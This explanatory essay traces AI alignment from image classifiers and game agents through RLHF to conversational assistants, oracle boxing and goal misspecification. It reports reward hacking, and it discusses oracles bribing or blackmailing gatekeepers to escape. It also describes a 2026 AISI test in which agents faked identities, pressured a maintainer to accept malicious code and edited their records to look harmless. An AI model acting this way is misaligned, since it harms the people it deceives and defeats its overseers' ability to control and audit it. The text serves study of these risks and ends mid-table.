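# From narrow AI to systems that converse: new alignment problems of persuasion and influence

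## Image classifiers, game players and language models

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system do what the people it should serve intend. In the 2010s, researchers studied it mostly through image classifiers, game-playing programs and imagined robots, whose outputs were labels, moves or physical actions. Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, produce language addressed to a person, and that language can change what the person believes and decides. An assistant can therefore mislead or flatter its users and leave them pleased with the result.

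The definition of alignment leaves open whose wishes count. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, points out that somebody has to choose between those of one user, a company, a country or all of humanity. Somebody also has to decide which wishes count, because a person's literal instructions can differ from what the person meant, and both can differ from what is good for that person. For example, a user may ask for reassurance about a bad business plan, get it from the assistant, and lose money as a result.

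Misspecification is a gap between what designers intended and what their data, objective or training procedure specifies. It can come from the data, for example when a system learns from text full of errors. It can also come from the training procedure. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a question-answering system whose answers can affect the events it predicts. If training rewards accurate predictions, it also favors self-fulfilling ones. Designers may also not have considered some situation that the system encounters after release.

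### Image classifiers and game players

Image classifiers and game players are narrow systems that each do one task and produce a fixed kind of output. Language models accept and produce almost any text.

| System | Input | Output | Training signal | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | A picture | A label from a fixed list | Pictures that people have labeled | A tiny change to the picture produces a wrong label |
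| Game player | The state of a game | A move | Win, loss or score | The program collects points without doing what the designers wanted |
| Language model | A passage of text | A likely next word, over and over | The word that actually came next | The text reads well but is false, harmful or beside the point |

To train an image classifier, people label a large collection of pictures. Software then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its labels mostly match the people's labels. In a finished product, the classifier usually performs one step of a larger program. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the search function in a collection of digital photos.

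The best-known failure of image classifiers is the adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but that the classifier labels wrongly, often with high confidence. For example, a classifier can label an altered photo of a panda "gibbon". The attacker looks for the small changes in pixel values that most affect the label, and these may have nothing to do with what a person would look at. Anyone who checks the picture can easily recognize the mistake, because the wrong label doesn't change how they see the panda.

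Designers usually train game players by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and training makes those that led to a higher reward more likely. Chess and Go suit this method because a computer can check who won. Other games have a score, which can be a poor measure of what the designers care about.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example. Researchers trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives no direct reward for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing. Instead, the agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over three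 targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. The agent did well at the task the score defined, so more training on the same score would not have fixed the problem.

OpenAI's proposed remedies included having the agent imitate human players and having people evaluate its behavior. Both later became regular steps in making assistants. OpenAI also warned in the post that when a neural network (the kind of trained program behind all these systems) has to estimate rewards, it can have adversarial examples of its own, meaning behavior that scores highly but matches no one's goals.

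### The cleaning robot

Also in 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out a research agenda on accidents. By an accident they meant that a designer had a certain task in mind, and the system that the designer built and deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Their running example was a fictional robot that cleans offices, and they used it to illustrate all five of their problems:

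- The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way (negative side effects).
- Its designers reward it for an office free of messes, and it covers the messes up or disables its own vision (reward hacking).
- It should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but people cannot check every such choice (scalable oversight).
- While trying out ways of mopping, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
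- Habits that it learned in an office prove dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

The people in these examples own vases and phones or provide information. In one version of reward hacking, the robot hides when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new types of mess. It interferes with human feedback by moving away, and it does not try to persuade anyone in any of the five cases. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only give recommendations to people, such as speech systems, typically had relatively limited potential to cause harm.

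### Learning a reward from human judgments

A formula for a clean table or a good backflip is hard to write, though most people can recognize either one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the hand-written score with one learned from human judgments. For Atari video games and simulated robots, a person watched two clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a number, and reinforcement learning trained the agent to obtain high numbers. Both processes ran at the same time, and the person judged new clips as the agent's behavior changed.

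The link between numbers and choices is a formula that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. If R(A) and R(B) are the predicted rewards of clips A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person chooses A over B is 50 percent. It rises to about 73 percent if A's reward is one point higher, and to about 88 percent if it is two points higher. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the choices people made.

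The method needed little human time. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task, judging less than 1 percent of what the agent did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, which treats mistakes as noise unrelated to the agent's behavior.

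A network of this kind is called a reward model. It learns to predict human ratings, and its scores are then used to train another model. The whole procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a reward model used in their place, rate highly.

### From language model to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. This training needs no human labels, because software can cut off a passage from the web and adjust the model to make the token that actually followed more probable. This first stage, called pre-training, repeats the process over hundreds of billions of words and produces a "base model" that can continue almost any kind of document.

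Kenton and colleagues treat web text as a case of misspecified data, because it contains biases and factual errors that filters only partly remove. The training objective, predicting the next word on a web page, also differs from the goal of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

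The same text also contains many attempts to influence people, which a model can learn to imitate, from advertisements and campaign speeches to sales scripts, flattery and fraud. Predicting such text well takes some grasp of what the people in it know and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with a short story that a base model completes. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of David's aim and Linda's ignorance of it.

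Marks and colleagues argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of their evidence comes from studies of the model's internal activity. Researchers found patterns that are strongly active when people in the training text behave sycophantically (agreeing or flattering at the expense of accuracy) or secretively. When the researchers switched on these patterns in a finished assistant, it began to behave the same way. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant keeps what pre-training taught it about flattery and secrecy, but we learn little from it about how often this affects the assistant's behavior without such intervention. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

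A base model can serve as a crude assistant if its prompt looks like a dialogue in which a helpful speaker talks next. Developers get better results by training the model further. Ouyang and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started with a base model called GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors as labelers.

In the first step, labelers demonstrated good responses to requests, which were mostly in English and written by customers or the labelers themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses, using about 13,000 prompts. A model trained by imitation learns the manner of the answers as well as their content, so one that learns from polite, confident replies will tend to sound polite and confident even when it has little basis for confidence.

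Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked four to nine of the model's responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons with the same formula used for the video clips, in which the difference between two responses' scores gives the probability that a labeler prefers one to the other.

The reward model learned the preferences of a particular group of labelers, who agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. They had not written most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's guess about what a user wanted could be wrong. The labelers' instructions prioritized helpfulness to the user for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness for the final evaluation. The labelers also filled in a form for each output, with entries for such things as invented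 facts, harmful advice, violent content and whether the output expressed an opinion, but none for flattery, pressure or manipulation.

In the last step the model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. For a prompt x and a response y, training raised the average value of

r(x, y) − β log(q(y|x) / p(y|x)).

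Here r is the reward model's score, q is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response, and p is the probability it assigned after training on the demonstrations alone. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the demonstrations, and the constant β sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, training could push the model toward odd text that the reward model overrates, the same kind of failure as the boat in the lagoon. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary next-word prediction so that the model would keep abilities it had gained from web text.

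Each round of this training consisted of one prompt and one response, so the score depended on how the reward model rated the response, not on what the person who asked later believed or did. A flattering answer and an informative one could earn the same score if the labelers liked both equally.

The method worked well by its own aims. Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarizing a text, where a response should add no facts, the InstructGPT models made things up in 21 percent of cases and GPT-3 in 41 percent. Training on human approval made the model more truthful on these tasks, where a labeler could compare the answer with the source. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Only 8.4 percent of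 the prompts in the rating data were chat, so the results provide little evidence about long personal conversations.

Developers have since varied this training method. Gabriel and colleagues describe one variant in which a second model does part of the raters' work by judging answers against a written list of principles. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the answer. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the essay by Marks and colleagues, the scale of post-training (all training after pre-training) increased substantially during 2025.

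By late 2026, assistants converse fluently in many languages and write working software. Many are also tool-using agents, which are language models that act through other programs to search the web, send email or make purchases. OpenAI reported more than one billion active users in July, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In early December, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

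## Whether a system that only talks is safe

A chatbot without tools cannot break a vase or short-circuit an outlet. It writes messages, and somebody has to read and act on them before anything else in the world changes. This might be a reason to worry less about conversational systems than about robots, as long as readers can recognize bad advice and reject it.

### Language agents, delegate agents and oracles

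Kenton and colleagues define a language agent as a machine learning system whose only actions are natural-language messages to people, such as a chatbot with no other software attached. A delegate agent acts in the world on a person's behalf, as a cleaning robot does. Most earlier work on alignment assumed a delegate agent, often a physical one, whose owner might have little chance to step in when something went wrong.

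An oracle AI is a system that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this design as a way to use a very capable AI safely. They considered a machine at least as intelligent as a person. Its operators would keep it on one isolated computer, let it read background information, and reset it when they wished.

The term "language agent" includes much more ordinary systems. They may chat freely instead of only answering questions, and they need not approach human intelligence. Kenton and colleagues wanted the term to cover models that already existed in 2021, such as GPT-3. They admit that the line between language agents and delegate agents "can be fuzzy", because an engineer could connect a language agent's output to machinery.

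### The argument from text-only output

The argument that a system of this kind is safe has three premises:

1. Serious harm requires direct action on the world.
2. A system that only produces text takes no direct action.
3. People who read the text remain free to refuse what it suggests.

The first two premises imply that the system cannot do serious harm by itself. The third addresses harm that a reader might do on the system's advice, since the reader can decline to follow it.

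*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* briefly and cautiously makes a similar argument. Amodei and colleagues list three trends that make accidents more likely: the growing use of reinforcement learning, more complex environments, and more autonomy. Under the third, they contrast recommendation and speech systems with machines that control industrial processes and can cause harm "in a way that humans cannot necessarily correct or oversee". So the safeguard they have in mind is a person who notices and corrects a bad recommendation.

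"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes the potential for harm from systems that only make recommendations to people as "typically" and "relatively" limited, and notes that safety problems can arise without any of the three trends it discusses. It compares these systems with ones that act directly on the world, and does not call them safe. The comparison also fitted the speech systems of 2016, which could not hold a long conversation.

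### Harm through the reader

A system that only talks can still cause serious harm. A swindler can ruin someone by telephone, and a wrong dose in a medical answer can injure a patient who trusts it. In both cases, someone other than the speaker carries out the harmful act. Kenton and colleagues dispute the idea that language agents have little ability to cause serious harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that even a perfectly isolated oracle affects the world through its answers. They suggest that news aggregators are already very weak manipulative oracles, because they deliver news that reinforces what their users think.

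Even a true answer can change events. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated an oracle that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose investors and customers react to its predictions. If the oracle publishes a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so publishing the prediction makes it wrong.

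Under the same rule, a prediction of 10.5 would come exactly true. Training that rewarded accurate published predictions would favor 10.5, and the oracle would produce much of the profit it forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke invented the rule, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how large such effects are in real markets. It does show how a system can change the world just by making true statements, without planning to.

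### The gatekeeper problem

The third premise depends on the reader's ability to say no. For an oracle, the most important reader is the gatekeeper, the person who decides whether it gets more access to the world. Operators can isolate the machine, but they have to read its answers to use it, and a sufficiently skilled oracle might talk them into giving it more freedom.

Armstrong and O'Rourke, drawing on the 2012 paper, list several ways an oracle could get itself released. It might pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, or blackmail the gatekeeper. It might also give answers that gradually shift events until they lead to its release, without the gatekeeper ever knowingly making that decision.

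Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that oracles may be safer than unrestricted AI but remain dangerous. They recommended sensible physical controls and more research on an oracle's motivations. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, adds that people may become dependent on the machine, but still calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs.

Kenton and colleagues regard the 2012 paper as the foundation of their own, and they agree that a sufficiently intelligent language agent might manipulate its gatekeepers into giving it control of physical equipment. But while the 2012 paper is about how to contain a superior intelligence, they focus on how designers' mistakes in data and training could lead to deceptive or manipulative language. A model of modest ability, with no aim of escaping, can still mislead a user if its training favored misleading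 answers.

A role-playing game devised by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky provides some informal evidence on gatekeepers. One player plays a confined AI and the other plays the gatekeeper. According to the rules summarized in the post *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the two exchange text for two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily agrees to the release. Real bribes and threats are off-limits, and a release obtained by a trick doesn't count.

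Gatekeepers have lost several of these games, although they could win by refusing. The article *AI-box experiment* quotes Yudkowsky's own account of three games he played after people began offering thousands of dollars as stakes. He won the first and lost the other two.

This evidence is weak. The players agree to keep the conversation secret, so outsiders can't tell which arguments worked or whether they would persuade a trained operator. The gatekeepers volunteered, and even those who played for money knew they were not releasing a real AI. They also had to keep talking for the full two hours, while a real operator could leave the room. On the other hand, a human played the AI, and a real AI might be more persuasive. The games give some reason to doubt that people will always refuse to release an AI just because they can, but they are little help in estimating how often persuasion would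 succeed.

### Oracles with nothing to gain from persuasion

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to remove the oracle's incentive to persuade its gatekeeper, so that safety would not depend on the gatekeeper's resolve. They assumed the worst case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence that aims to escape and can always find a message that would get it out.

In their first design, the counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world, compares the outcome with the hidden answer, and gives a reward for accuracy. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and read its answer afterwards. Its reward is

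R = I × S(F, o).

Here, I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the quantity the oracle is asked to estimate, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which gives the best average score to an oracle that reports the expected value of F.

The oracle gains nothing by persuading people, because its reward is zero whenever people read its answer. It maximizes its reward by reporting what it expects F to be if nobody sees the answer. In the simulation with the 26 companies, a small neural network trained this way learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden. Its published predictions were still inaccurate, because publishing them changed the profits.

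This protection limits operators to questions whose answers an automatic system can later check, and that system must itself resist manipulation. To learn whether a medical treatment works, operators would have to carry out the trial even when the prediction stays hidden. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer is hidden, because the first could predict this and base its answer on a world in which people read the second oracle's reply.

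The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". Training must reward each answer separately. Otherwise the oracle could give a series of harmless answers that add up to a dangerous message. Two oracles can create the same problem. Suppose operators are confident that a five-bit answer, one of 32 options, is safe. Two oracles giving five bits each can produce 1,024 combined answers, which nobody has checked.

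Neither design allows anything like a normal conversation. Assistants write long replies on almost any subject, and developers train them on the judgments of people who have read such replies, which is the reverse of how a counterfactual oracle is trained. An assistant's safety still depends a good deal on the reader's ability to refuse what it suggests.

### Reasons to expect language agents to be safer

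Kenton and colleagues nonetheless give two reasons why language agents may be safer than delegate agents. The first is that a system limited to messages has fewer ways to take control of its surroundings and cannot directly cause physical accidents. The second is that a more restricted agent seems easier to control, so they suggest aligning language agents first.

The second reason is that a language agent can explain itself in words, which people should find easier to follow than an explanation from a robot acting in the physical world. Kenton and colleagues add that training has to give the system an incentive to explain itself truthfully and usefully. An explanation may also persuade a reader, so a convincing one doesn't prove that the system is behaving well. Kenton and colleagues expect the internal workings of language agents to be about as hard to understand as those of delegate agents.

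The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further, arguing in a 2023 essay that language agents greatly reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or its long-term prospects. But they use "language agent" in a different sense, to mean a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan and act toward a goal. The program stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences.

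Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which each resident is such an agent. The program records what a resident observes, then uses the model to pick out the memories that matter and plan the resident's day. One resident, Sam Moore, decides to run in a local election and spends the day persuading the neighbors. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, these agents are closer to delegate agents, since they pursue goals and may act through other software or robots.

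Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that plain language helps with three difficulties:

- **Stating the goal.** Researchers once rewarded a program for the height of the underside of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one. It flipped the red brick over instead. A language model that receives the request in English knows that flipping the brick isn't stacking.
- **Learning the right goal.** A program that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys when it already had plenty. An agent that understands what keys are for should stop.
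- **Reading the plan.** People, or another AI system, can read the stored goals and plans and stop the agent if it is planning something dangerous.

Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from artificial general intelligence, AI with broad human-level ability, illustrates the effect. It multiplies four probabilities: roughly, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, that some systems then seek power, that people fail to stop them, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. The result is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10 percent.

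Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third probabilities by ten and halve the second, which lowers the total to about 0.05 percent. With milder reductions they get 1.9 percent, almost 40 times as much. No measurement supports either set of reductions, so the figures mainly show how much the conclusion depends on the size of the assumed benefit.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss the possibility that the underlying model has its own goals. They find this less worrying than it sounds, partly because nobody tells the model that its output controls an agent, and partly because people could read anything it stored in the agent's memory. The first reason no longer holds for many systems, whose prompts describe the available tools and what they do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow that building no agents at all may be safer, but they worry that goal-directed behavior could emerge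 unexpectedly in oracles too.

Kenton and colleagues expect safety to come from limiting a system to sending messages, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect it to come from goals and plans that people can read. A model connected to tools is no longer limited to sending messages, but people may still be able to read its goals and plans.

### Tool use

In a tool-using agent, the model writes a command in an agreed format. Software outside the model recognizes the command, runs it, and adds the result to the text the model processes next. The model still produces only text, so whether a line counts as advice or as an action depends on whether a person reads it or a program executes it.

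The second premise therefore remains true of a language agent by definition, but it does not cover an assistant that can send email or run code. The 2012 paper considered how an oracle might persuade its operators to give it such access. Developers and users have since granted this access of their own accord, because it makes the systems more useful.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against misuse.

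In 10 of the 122 runs, between July 25 and July 28, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent cases.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, software that outsiders can propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir, an outsider, warned the maintainer, and that the agent tried to discredit Demir from another false account. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no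 evidence of real-world harm.

Deception was central to this attempt. The agent could write and submit the code by itself, but a person on the software project had to approve it, so the agent used false identities and social pressure to try to get that approval. It also messaged people directly, trying to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. Some of the other actions had different targets. For example, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge.

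The case differs from the older story of the oracle in its box because AISI had already provided internet access, and no agent tried to break out of the isolated test environment. The deception also depended on tools, since a chatbot confined to one conversation can't open accounts and pose as several people who agree with each other. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the case from three others the company had reported in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Liu and Gold's CNN report, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, AISI had never seen such severe unprompted deception aimed at a real person.

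Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The agent also had no instruction to avoid deceiving people, because experience with earlier models had not made one seem necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

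AISI cannot say how likely such behavior is outside these test conditions, which differ from those of public products. It is also uncertain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. An October follow-up by AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures contributed to the incident. There is some evidence of similar behavior in a later model. *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges* (Gooding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts and deceptive code proposals in simulated open-source projects.

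The incident counts against part of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument. The agent received its task in plain language, but common sense did not keep it within limits that its operators had left unstated. Readable records helped AISI's staff work out afterwards what had happened, but the first alert came from unusual network traffic, because AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the agents' behavior during the test.

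The third of the three premises holds, but in a weaker form. The maintainer could refuse and did, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer also had code to inspect and a warning from an outsider. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom or a business plan may have no way to check the answer and no one else to point out that it is wrong.

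## Why good conversation is hard to specify

The designers who train a system to answer questions have much the same problem as a user who can't check its answers. Training needs a measure of success, and for most conversations nobody has a reliable one. The difficulty is clearer if we compare labeling a photo of a cat, winning a game of Go, and answering someone who asks "Should I leave my job?"

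### Three tasks compared

| | Labeling a cat photo | Winning at Go | "Should I leave my job?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success? | The label matches the picture | The program wins under the rules | People disagree: it could be a happier user, a richer one, or a well-considered decision |
| Who measures it? | People who labeled the photo | A computer that applies the rules | A rater who reads the answer, or the user |
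| When does the result become known? | Before training starts | At the end of the game | Months or years later, and never completely |
| Can the output change the measurement? | No | Moves change the board, but not the rule for deciding who won | Yes, by changing what the user does and what the user or rater thinks |

Vague goals also occur outside conversation. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) contrasted Go with self-driving cars. Designers can define a winning board in Go, but they can't easily write a formula for passenger comfort or for when a car should cross a double line even though California law forbids it.

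Advice on the job question is also hard to judge because the user may need a year to find out whether leaving was wise, and will never see how staying would have turned out. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, discuss a more extreme question, how to have a healthy climate in 100 years. Waiting a century to score the answer would be too slow for training, and bad advice could do a lot of damage in the meantime. Developers of assistants avoid the wait by rating answers immediately, so the rating reflects how good the advice looks before anyone has tried it.

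Conversation differs most from the other two tasks in the last row of the table. In image recognition, as Everitt and colleagues note, the labels come from an independent source, so the classifier's answer can't affect them. A Go program is supposed to change the board, but no move can change the rule that decides who won.

An answer to the job question can affect both the outcome and the person who judges it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people reported following an AI system's advice on careers, health and relationships after 20-minute conversations. If the assistant recommends leaving and the user leaves, the assistant has partly caused the result. The answer may also change the user's idea of a good career, and so the standard by which the user later judges the advice. During training, an answer can sway the rater, so the system can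 score well without giving good advice.

### Three sources of misspecification

Kenton and colleagues sort designers' mistakes into three groups: mistakes in the data, in the training process, and in preparing for situations that training did not cover (distributional shift).

They were concerned about errors and biases in web training data, and also that language models would learn from text written by other language models. This could create a feedback loop in which a model becomes more confident in claims because earlier models made them. For the job question, people who write online about quitting may be unusually unhappy or unusually successful, so a model trained on their posts could have a distorted picture of what usually happens.

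Training can produce the wrong behavior even if the data are fine. For example, designers may want an agent to ignore the possibility that people will interrupt it. The standard reinforcement learning algorithm Q-learning produces such an agent, but SARSA, another standard algorithm, does not. An example from language is the question-answering system mentioned earlier, which can make its own predictions come true.

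Kenton and colleagues illustrate distributional shift with a 2020 test in which someone asked GPT-3, "Which colorless green ideas sleep furiously?" GPT-3 answered as if such ideas existed. Showing it examples of how to respond to nonsense helped with this question and some others, but not reliably. Training can leave such behavior undetermined because many models fit the training data equally well and behave differently only in new situations. An assistant might give sensible career advice to users like those in its training data, and give the same advice to someone whose visa depends on staying with one employer.

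### Self-fulfilling answers

The simulated profit forecasts described earlier could be self-fulfilling. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues point out that a trusted forecast predicting that a company's shares will soon be worthless could bankrupt the company. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a system with much freedom in phrasing its answers may choose wording that helps them come true. But people who ask about future risks usually want a warning that leads them to prevent what it predicts.

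The counterfactual oracle described earlier avoids this incentive by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer. But *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that a person who asks a question is going to read the answer, so the prediction describes the wrong world. The alternative is to look for a prediction that remains correct after people have read it. If p is the probability that the system reports for an event, it should satisfy

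P(event, given that people read the answer p) = p.

Several values of p can often satisfy this equation, and choosing between them affects what happens. Suppose a user asks how likely they are to be in the same job in a year. If the answer is below 50 percent, the user starts applying elsewhere, and the chance of staying becomes 20 percent. If the answer is 50 percent or more, the user stops looking, and the chance becomes 90 percent. Both "20 percent" and "90 percent" are accurate answers.

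A common penalty for such predictions is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the stated probability p is accurate, the average penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for "20 percent" and 0.09 for "90 percent". Training to minimize this penalty would favor the answer that keeps the user in the job, whether or not the job is any good, because that answer makes the user's future easier to predict.

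Most assistant training does not create this incentive, because the rating comes before the outcome. The incentive could arise if developers trained an assistant on what users later report about their lives, which might otherwise seem a good way to account for delayed outcomes.

### Whose wishes the answer should serve

Even if we could measure outcomes perfectly, we would still have to decide which outcome to aim for. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets, and the best reply to the same person can differ depending on the target. Suppose a user who works in a care home feels exhausted and writes, "Should I leave my job? Answer yes or no." The user has complained for three years without applying anywhere else, and doesn't know that a nearby clinic is hiring and pays more.

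| Target | The system does what... | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | "Yes" or "no", without explanation |
| Expressed intentions | the user means | Help in thinking the decision through |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behavior suggests they prefer | Stay, as the user has done for three years |
| Informed preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | Apply to the clinic |
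| Well-being | is objectively best for the user | Take time off now, because the exhaustion threatens the user's health |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Leave, but give enough notice to protect the residents' care |

The example is only an illustration, and one could defend other replies under most of these headings.

Gabriel finds a problem with each target. A system can follow instructions too literally, as in the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Following intentions is better, but a person's intentions may be harmful or misinformed.

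A system can observe revealed preferences, but many different sets of preferences can explain the same behavior. The care worker may have stayed because they love the work or because they fear unemployment. People also choose things that harm them, and they adapt to bad circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that someone who has had few opportunities may come to expect little. An assistant that relied on the worker's past behavior could help keep them in a job they had merely grown used to.

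Informed preferences correct for ignorance, but somebody has to decide what a better-informed user would want, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt themselves or others. Well-being avoids much of this, and Gabriel thinks people agree fairly widely about its core elements, such as health, security, relationships and autonomy. But stealing something may be in a person's interest without their being entitled to do it. A target based on one person's interests also needs rules for weighing them against other people's, such as the care home residents'.

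Gabriel favors principles based on values, partly because they can combine the other targets. For example, a system might follow the user's wishes unless this would harm someone else. This leaves open which principles to use and who may choose them. Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way of choosing, since people with reasonable moral views will continue to disagree.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely to put into practice. It proposes treating values as criteria that people use to make choices, excluding those that are just means to something else. Developers could then ask people about choices they have made. The care worker might say that they look for work where they have time to talk to patients, which is more useful for giving advice than a general statement that they value compassion.

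RLHF comes closest to aligning a system with revealed preferences, but mainly those of the raters, who may never have met anyone in the user's position. Developers now also make some of the choices explicitly, in published rules for how their assistants should behave.

Even if today's models can recognize good advice without anyone specifying it, Dragan says developers still have to turn that knowledge into the goal of training. In 2015, Dragan worried that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a house of cards because it couldn't tell that people would want to keep it. By 2024, Google's Gemini could recognize that they would.

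Asking the model directly did not solve the problem. In one of Dragan's examples, a model was asked whether to make people merely think they were happy if improving their lives was too costly. It said no when asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when asked for only a yes or no. Later models may be more consistent, but training on a model's own judgment would still require a way to tell which of its answers to trust.

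### Goodhart's law

Developers who cannot measure good advice directly have to use a substitute, such as a reward model's score. That substitute is subject to Goodhart's law, from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Kenton and colleagues apply the law to any objective that designers give an AI system to optimize.

A small example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen. A model can give three answers to a question, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives the first two 49 percent of the time each and the third 2 percent of the time. The reward model's score gives 60 percent weight to quality and 40 percent to an irrelevant feature, such as impressive formatting. If only the third answer has this feature, with a value of 1, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The worst answer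 scores highest, but the model gives it so rarely that the score still looks like a good guide to quality.

The effect of training depends on β, the constant in the InstructGPT formula that sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. A smaller β means stronger optimization. With full optimization, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β).

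| | Share of the worst answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
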